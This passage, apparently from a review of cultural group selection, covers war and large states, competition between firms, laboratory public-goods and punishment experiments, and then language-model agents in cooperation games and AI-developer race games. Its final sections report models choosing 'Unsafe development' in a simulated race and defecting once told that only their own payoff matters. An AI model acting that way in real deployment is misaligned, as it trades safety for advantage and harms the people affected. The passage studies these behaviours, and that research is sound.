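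### War and large states

On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, one people could displace others across thousands of kilometres. In 2013, Turchin, Currie, Turner and Gavrilets used this difference in a simulation of Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Simulated communities could gain or lose costly institutions that hold large societies together, and war favoured communities with more of them. War was most intense where chariots and cavalry had spread. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in the historical pattern of large states, compared with 16% when it left out the spread of military technology.

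Currie, Turchin and colleagues tested the idea again in 2020 with statistics on the largest societies over 3,000 years. These societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and closer to the steppe, a proxy for the intensity of war, but not where the land was naturally better for farming. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated farming states and steppe confederations over the same period. Bennett had to identify several regional advances in military and agricultural efficiency to match the historical record closely, so the match is a weaker test than if the model had predicted those advances.

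In this research, the strength of competition between groups (λ in the two-level equation) varies. The 2013 simulation includes costly institutions, but the historical data it matches record only the size and location of states. A state with better cavalry could grow large by conquest even if its members cooperated no better than those of its rivals. The data fit the theory that war spread costly norms, but they would look much the same if war had spread only better ways of fighting.

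### Competition between firms

Competition between firms varies across industries and over time, which makes its effects easier to study. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, used survey data on how much people trust others, covering manufacturing industries in the United States and Germany. Trust was higher among people whose firms faced more competition. It also rose when competition increased in people's state and when people moved to a more competitive industry. Handley and Mathew call this the most direct support for cultural group selection before their own study.

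The result for people who changed industry is the most informative because it measures changes in the same person. If competition only drove distrustful firms out of business, moving would not alter anyone's trust. The movers may have learned the norms of their new workplaces, as migrants do in the models, or they may have reacted to colleagues needing one another more. Trust is also a self-reported attitude, and it requires much less sacrifice than contributing to a common effort. Smith points out that when a firm fails, its employees usually find other jobs, so competition between firms selects among customs without much effect on who has children.

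Francois and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, described in *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018). Two anonymous players each received €10 and chose how much to put in a pool, which grew by half before they divided it equally. Each euro therefore returned 75 cents to its giver, and contributions declined from round to round. In a second version, a pair received its pool only if it contributed at least as much as another, randomly chosen pair. Contributions were higher in every round and did not decline, and players afterwards reported more trust in other people.

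The second version also gave selfish players a reason to contribute. When everybody gives €10, each player ends with €15. A player who gave nothing would end with €17.50 in the ordinary game but only €10 in the competitive game, because that player's pair would lose its pool. If all players give the same amount, whatever it is, none gains by giving less. Competition thus turned a game in which the selfish choice is always to give nothing into one with many possible stable norms, much as fines and gossip do in the village with a tipping point. The players' response is evidence that people cooperate when rivalry makes it worthwhile. No pair copied or replaced another, so the experiment did not test whether cooperative groups spread.

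### Contributing and punishing in the laboratory

Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, tested whether rivalry makes people more willing to punish free riders. They divided Dutch students into groups of six and gave each student €2 to keep or to put in a group account. In the competitive version, two groups divided a bonus of €43.20 according to how much each had contributed. A contribution of €2 brought every member of the group, including the contributor, €0.60 and took the same amount from every member of the other group. The payoffs per person form an interaction matrix:

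| | Everyone in the rival group contributes | Nobody in the rival group contributes |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone contributes** | €3.60 | €7.20 |
| **Nobody contributes** | €2.00 | €5.60 |

A group that contributes earns €1.60 more per person than one that does not, whatever its rival does. But when both groups contribute, they earn less than if both had kept their money, because they are competing for a fixed bonus. This resembles the arms race in Gavrilets's contests. Within each group, a student who contributes loses €1.40.

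For comparison, other students played in single groups with no rival. Rebers and Koopmans ran two versions of this control so that the sums at stake would not explain any difference. One used the payoffs of a group whose rival contributes everything (the low payoffs), and the other used those of a group whose rival contributes nothing (the high payoffs). After one round of contributions, the students could pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group, with each €0.10 removing €0.30. The results below cover 122 students, except for the first column, which comes from a separate pilot with 87 students and no punishment.

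| | Contributed, no punishment possible | Contributed, punishment possible | Spent on punishing free riders | Spent on punishing contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single group, low payoffs | 38% | 40% | €0.17 | €0.04 |
| Single group, high payoffs | 36% | 43% | €0.17 | €0.07 |
| Two competing groups | 70% | 53% | €0.39 | €0.07 |

Without punishment, rivalry between groups nearly doubled the share of students who contributed. When students knew that punishment would follow, the difference between 53% and about 41% was small enough to be due to chance. Rivalry more than doubled spending on punishing free riders but barely changed spending on punishing contributors, which is what Rebers and Koopmans expected if group selection had shaped the habit of punishing.

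The support is modest. In an analysis that allows for the similarity of students in the same group, a difference in punishment as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Rebers and Koopmans accept this result because they had predicted the direction of the difference. Students' spending on punishment depended far more on how much they expected others to punish than on rivalry, which increased punishment by making students respond more strongly to those expectations. In terms of the models, the experiment measures how rivalry with another group affects the strength of punishment within a group.

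Other experiments vary the kind of competition. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that competition between groups sharply raised contributions, even though the experimenters formed new groups in every round. Average earnings also rose, whereas punishment often costs more than the cooperation it brings is worth. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game. Players trusted their partners more when they were competing for money, whether against other groups or against members of their own. But those who competed within their own group were less trustworthy, a result relevant to the scale of competition, s in the formula for group fitness.

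Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, came closest to reproducing group selection. The groups that earned least could no longer play, and contributions became very high. In comparison treatments, players competed without the threat of extinction, or the least successful individuals were eliminated instead of whole groups. In the models, a successful group replaces each extinct one and passes on its norm. The experiment did not include this replacement, so it measures how people behave under the threat of extinction.

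Experimenters have also tested whether cooperation can spread peacefully when a less successful group watches a more successful one. In two such experiments, watching raised cooperation in the first round and made players more inclined to return favours. The effect faded as players kept interacting with their own group, and overall cooperation did not differ significantly from that of groups that could not watch. The model of payoff-biased imitation would predict this pattern if the watching group began to copy but never passed its tipping point. The experiments did not measure tipping points, so the cause of the decline is still unknown.

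### Rules that people design for themselves

Smith doubts that people copy the majority against their own interest, partly because of results from economic games. Players who could see what others did mostly copied whoever earned the most. These were usually the most selfish players, so social learning often reduced cooperation. This is evidence against the models in which conformity protects costly helping, but much weaker evidence against those in which people copy successful groups.

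Smith also doubts that people punish anyone who breaks a norm simply because it is the norm, and cites experiments in which people tended to punish when doing so was likely to bring them more cooperation later. The students in Amsterdam are a partial exception, since they punished anonymously and had no later round in which to benefit. But Rebers and Koopmans concede that a habit that evolved in small groups, where punishing benefited the punisher, could produce the same behaviour among strangers.

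Smith proposes instead that people notice when their group works badly and design better rules. In the 1970s, the Turkish fishing village of Alanya was overfishing its waters. After about ten years of trial and error, the villagers agreed on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch. They didn't copy it from a more successful village, and no rival group forced it on them. Some of California's groundwater users also devised their own limits on pumping without group competition, although neighbouring districts later borrowed them. In the example of the imaginary coast, villages would adopt the rule one by one because their members had worked out that it would give them 12 instead of 10.

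Cooperation among foragers can also change within a generation, which is too fast for a process that needs 500 years. Smith adds that a survey of 60 societies found that people everywhere considered much the same behaviour moral, including helping relatives, helping the group, returning favours and being brave. If punishment could sustain any norm, one would expect norms to vary more, unless groups with harmful norms have already disappeared.

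Handley and Mathew argue that self-interested design cannot explain the Kenyan norms. Herders know how many people die in cattle raids, and elders regularly try to negotiate peace. Yet the prevailing norms discourage Turkana from raiding almost a million other Turkana and encourage them to raid neighbouring peoples. If people wrote rules for their own benefit, they would have strong reason to extend the ban to raids on those neighbours. This argument is strong against the simplest version of Smith's alternative but weaker against versions that allow for bargaining, because a ban on raiding other peoples is useless unless they adopt it too, and no common authority can enforce it. The friendship between the Rendille and the Samburu suggests that two peoples can sometimes agree on such a ban without a common authority.

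Both accounts predict that when groups compete, the more cooperative ones will prosper. They differ on what causes variation between groups. Smith thinks historical records and long-term studies could help settle that question.

Experiments can vary competition precisely but last only for hours or days. Participants arrive with norms they have been learning since childhood, and the experimenters observe how they apply those norms to a new game. A study of 12 societies by Marlowe and coauthors partly connects the experimental evidence with evidence from human societies. Two of the societies were especially willing to punish, which the researchers suggested came from their recent history of war. Two societies are too few to rule out other causes, but the pattern agrees with what happened when Rebers and Koopmans introduced a rival group.

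### Rivalry among groups without the norm

None of these studies measures rivalry among non-cooperating groups separately from other rivalry. Nobody has estimated $k_{NN}$ in the interaction matrix while holding the other three entries fixed. Handley and Mathew studied peoples who all raid and all have norms of cooperation among themselves. The records from New Guinea count defeated clans without classifying them by norm, and the research on firms measures competition without separating cooperative firms from uncooperative ones.

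In the laboratory games, $k_{NN}$ was zero by design. When two groups in Rebers and Koopmans's experiment both contribute nothing, they split the bonus equally and neither loses anything to the other. A group loses to rivalry only when it faces a group that contributes, and the loss is €3.60 per person whether or not the group itself contributes. Similarly, two pairs who contribute nothing in the game by Francois and colleagues each keep their €10.

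Rivalry between real groups is unlikely to stay at a fixed level. In *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, Van Lange and Bergmann argue from decades of research that people tend to mistrust other groups intuitively, and that experiencing the other side's favouritism can turn this into distrust based on evidence. Relations can worsen into open hostility when one group's gain is the other's loss and people feel threatened. This supports the idea that conflict leads to more conflict. The spillover argument also requires that people who have learned to distrust one rival become more hostile to a third group that has done them no harm, and this evidence does not show whether they do.

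The game that Rebers and Koopmans used could isolate the missing payoff if two groups that both contribute nothing each lost €1 per person. They would then earn €4.60 per person instead of €5.60, and the other three payoffs would stay the same. If 10% of groups contributed and groups multiplied in proportion to their earnings, the share of contributing groups would rise by 4.9 percentage points in one step instead of 2.7. An experimenter could let groups see one another's earnings and change their own rules between rounds, then check whether groups adopted contribution faster. The experimenter could also let non-contributing groups raid a contributing one, to see whether they do so after fighting each other.

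## Group competition among artificial agents

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Agents built on them, like human volunteers, already have habits when an experiment begins. But an experimenter can run the same agent hundreds of times, change one sentence of its instructions and compare the results. Researchers have used these agents in games to study cooperation in teams and the adoption of norms. They have also used similar games to study competition between companies that develop AI.

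### Teams of language models

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the theory of Efferson and colleagues that repeated interaction and group rivalry promote cooperation most when combined. Six agents, all running on the same small model (Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning or Cogito 14b), played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each, two defectors earned 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earned 5 while the cooperator earned 0. The instructions called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the word "cooperate" would not influence the agents. Either player could end a match early.

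In one version of the tournament, every agent played every other, without teams. In another, two teams of three competed for the higher total score, and agents met only members of the other team. The third version combined the two, so agents played both teammates and rivals. Tonini and Galke ran each version five times per model. The table gives the share of moves that were cooperative, with the share for opening moves in brackets:

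| | Repeated play only | Team competition only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% (27%) | 23% (26%) | 32% (39%) |
| Phi4 | 21% (29%) | 13% (29%) | 43% (43%) |
| Cogito | 50% (61%) | 59% (71%) | 55% (65%) |

For Qwen3 and Phi4, the combined version produced the most cooperation, and most of the gain came from matches between teammates, which made up six of the 15 matches. If all matches were equally long and agents treated rivals as they did under team competition alone, a rough estimate from the totals is that Phi4 agents cooperated with teammates in about 88% of moves and Qwen3 agents in about 46%. Cogito showed the smallest difference between teammates and rivals. It also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so its high cooperation may reflect a habit more than a strategy.

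The result resembles the behaviour of the players in Papua New Guinea, but the agents' instructions could have produced it without rivalry. Tonini and Galke told agents to seek the highest personal score in the version without teams, the highest group score under team competition, and both in the combined version. Cooperating with a teammate always raises the team's total, from 5 to 6 if the teammate cooperates and from 2 to 5 if not. Defecting against a rival also always raises it, from 3 to 5 if the rival cooperates and from 0 to 1 if not. An agent that follows its instructions will therefore cooperate with teammates and defect against rivals. Tonini and Galke could separate the two explanations by giving a single team a shared score and no opponents.

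The tournaments also had no selection, since no team died out or copied another. Both teams ran on the same model with the same instructions, so neither counted as the adopting group.

### Norms in words

In most of the models described so far, people imitate by copying a type or a number, such as the amount of fish to take. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* compares this kind of imitation with the behaviour of language model agents. Its simulated community harvests a renewable resource, and members can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. Agents receive no table of payoffs and must work out the consequences of their choices from what happens to them and their neighbours.

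When the agents follow fixed rules, an agent that meets a richer one may copy its harvesting effort, its readiness to monitor others and its preferred limit on catches, with small random changes. Language model agents instead read about their neighbours' results, each propose a norm in a sentence, and vote. Everyone receives the winning sentence word for word before the next round. Each agent then decides for itself how much to harvest under the norm and whether a neighbour has broken it, so the same norm can lead to different behaviour in different models.

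Voting prolonged runs more than observing successful neighbours did when each was tested alone. Runs lasted at most 50 rounds and ended earlier if the resource collapsed or an agent starved. They lasted 16 rounds on average when agents could neither observe successful neighbours nor vote, 18 when they could only observe, and 27 when they could only vote. Among agents that started with selfish beliefs, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant", runs with voting alone lasted 38 rounds. Observing neighbours may not help such agents much because the richest neighbour has often just overfished.

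A shared sentence could also help competition between groups, since it makes members of one group alike while leaving other groups free to choose a different sentence. The simulation has only one community, so it doesn't test this and its interaction matrix would be empty.

### Who sets the goals

Anagnou and Salge (2026) object in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that in most such studies the experimenter supplies both the payoffs and the goal. Cooperation or conflict then follows largely from the game, as it would in a formal model. The experiments show that language models can sustain a norm when given a reason to, but not which norms they would form on their own.

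One example is a game by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents repeatedly decide how much to give one another. After each game the more successful half survive, and new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. But every agent had instructions to maximise its units, and each new generation read advice only from the most successful agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds that selection may not have caused these changes. Agents would also become more generous over time if their model tended to make the advice more generous when rewriting it. Comparing the results with runs in which survival is random would show whether this is happening.

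Experiments on people also specify payoffs, but Anagnou and Salge reply that researchers know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory and very little about what language models act as if they care about. If a company asked its purchasing agent for a low price without scoring the result, and the agent also tended to help whoever it dealt with, the agent's training would help determine which mattered more. Anagnou and Salge propose comparing instructions that state a payoff with instructions that leave the judgement to the model, and comparing models before and after the final stages of training.

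*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents' contributions to a group can depend heavily on their stated goal. Six agents received 40 units each and had ten rounds to contribute to a common pool. If the pool fell short of 120, a disaster destroyed everyone's remaining units with a known probability. When that probability was zero, contributing brought no benefit, yet four of the five models still contributed, three of them about 20 units each, an equal share of the target. Removing moral language from the instructions made little difference. Adding that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered cut the average contribution from 18 units to 0.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed it for Grok 4.20.

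This supports the objection, because one sentence turned cooperative agents into selfish ones. It also suggests that these models start the game with a habit of sharing equally. Tonini and Galke's results are therefore best read as evidence of how agents carry out a team goal, and they provide little evidence about whether rivalry would give agents such a goal.

### AI developers and the threshold game

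Companies and laboratories that build AI are also groups that may adopt or reject a costly norm. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) offered an early evolutionary model of when researchers would follow voluntary ethics guidelines, which had multiplied with little visible effect on behaviour.

In the model, 100 researchers work in groups, such as laboratories. Each has an endowment of 1 and can give up a fraction c to follow the norm. If the share of followers in a group reaches a threshold, everyone in it is safe. Otherwise, with probability r, every member loses a fraction m of the endowment. Both r and m describe researchers' beliefs about the danger, which may be wrong. Researchers copy one another according to the Fermi rule.

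Following the norm benefits a researcher only if it brings the group up to the threshold. Let q be the chance that the group is exactly one follower short without that researcher. LaCroix and Mohseni's payoffs then imply that followers earn more on average than other researchers when

$$r\,m\,q > c.$$

Suppose that rm is 0.5, the cost is 0.1, the threshold is half the group, and half of all researchers follow the norm. In groups of four, q is 0.375 and the expected benefit is 0.19, so the norm spreads. In groups of 20, q is 0.18 and the expected benefit is 0.09, so the norm declines. With the same rm, cost and threshold, the norm spreads in groups of four only if more than about 8% of researchers follow it at the start. It then settles at about 69%, because above that share most groups are safe without another follower.

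LaCroix and Mohseni show that the advantage of cooperating always falls as groups grow or the cost of cooperating rises, and always increases with perceived risk. They recommend modest, low-cost norms, agreed in small groups that people join voluntarily. For a global agreement such as the one UNESCO was then drafting, they suggest a common framework that lets each state fill in the details. They also consider overstating the danger less harmful than understating it, which is hard to reconcile with their call to estimate risks accurately.

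The finding about small groups depends on whom researchers copy. In any one group, those who ignore the norm earn c more than those who follow it. Small groups help because researchers also compare themselves with people in other groups, some of which have failed. When Huynh and colleagues removed that comparison by treating the six agents at one table as the whole population, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed for nine rounds and then stopped. At a risk of 90%, populations selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. With 30 agents mixing between tables, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its share, at least when the risk was 50% or more.

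Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked language models to write selfish and collective strategies, then let 512 simulated users copy whichever did better. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone earned little. In their public goods game, each unit contributed returns half a unit to its giver in a group of four, but only 0.03 units in a group of 64.

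Celiktemel and coauthors (2026) provide the most direct test of selection between groups of agents. Huynh and colleagues report that the instructions agents passed on drifted into defection when individuals competed but remained cooperative when groups competed.

The evidence on perceived risk is mixed. Huynh and colleagues tested language models on a game first played by humans. In the original human experiment, groups reached the target in half the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%, as LaCroix and Mohseni would expect. In Huynh and colleagues' study, four of the five language models contributed almost the same amount at every risk above zero. Three of them usually correctly identified the choice with the higher payoff when asked, but kept contributing as before.

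In LaCroix and Mohseni's model, a group's payoff depends only on its own members. All four rivalry losses are therefore zero, as in Gavrilets's games against nature. A careful laboratory never loses customers or staff to a careless one, so cooperation can fail in the model without a race between developers.

### Falling behind in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 340 people online and paired them as rival companies in a race. In each round, both chose Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the company in front won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level.

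Unsafe choices also earned more points in every round. Two safe companies earned 1 point each and two unsafe ones earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. At the end, however, a winner could lose everything. A company that had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment, and one that had done so half the time faced half that risk.

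From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, and 64% of the time when it was 10%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

The history of the race predicted people's choices better. People were much more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose Unsafe when they were behind, but this link is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both companies had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in the fullest analysis, which was only just distinguishable from chance. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos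 and Han found these patterns in analyses they added after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when last (33%) than when leading (20%). But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). Some agents may also lose track of the race, since a small model in the study recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22% of the time.

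### What the race holds fixed

In each round, the companies in effect divide 4 points in proportion to their speed, and a safe company gives up 1 point to be safe. When a safe company faces an unsafe rival, its share is 0.4 points below an even split and the rival's is 0.4 points above. So $k_{AN}$ is 0.4, $k_{NA}$ is −0.4, and both $k_{AA}$ and $k_{NN}$ are zero. These values are the same in every treatment.

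The treatments change the final payoffs instead. A company that always chooses Safe earns 59 points on average against another like it and 5.4 against one that always chooses Unsafe. With the rules of the game and the replicator equation, one can work out what happens in a population containing only these two kinds of company:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe company meets a safe one | Unsafe company meets an unsafe one | Share of safe companies needed for safety to spread |
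|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | safety always dies out |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | 3% |

The table shows the effect of a penalty on being unsafe. Raising the risk lowers unsafe companies' payoffs by the same proportion whether they meet each other or safe companies, and the loss comes from their own choices, not from anything a rival does. The lower payoffs when unsafe companies meet are therefore not evidence of fiercer rivalry among non-adopters.

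Adding companies does not isolate the missing entry either, because going from two companies to five lowers the payoff per round by 1.2 in both an all-unsafe race (from 2 to 0.8) and an all-safe race. Pham and colleagues found no steady change in behaviour as the number of companies rose from three to five.

None of the team tournaments or developer games varies rivalry among non-adopters separately. In the race, an experimenter could do so by making two unsafe companies damage each other. At a maximum risk of 60%, if each lost an extra 10 points, the share of safe companies needed for safety to spread would fall from 68% to 53%. This assumes that companies keep to one kind of behaviour and change it only by copying more successful ones. But participants tended to answer one Unsafe choice with another, so stronger rivalry between two unsafe companies might keep both unsafe for longer.
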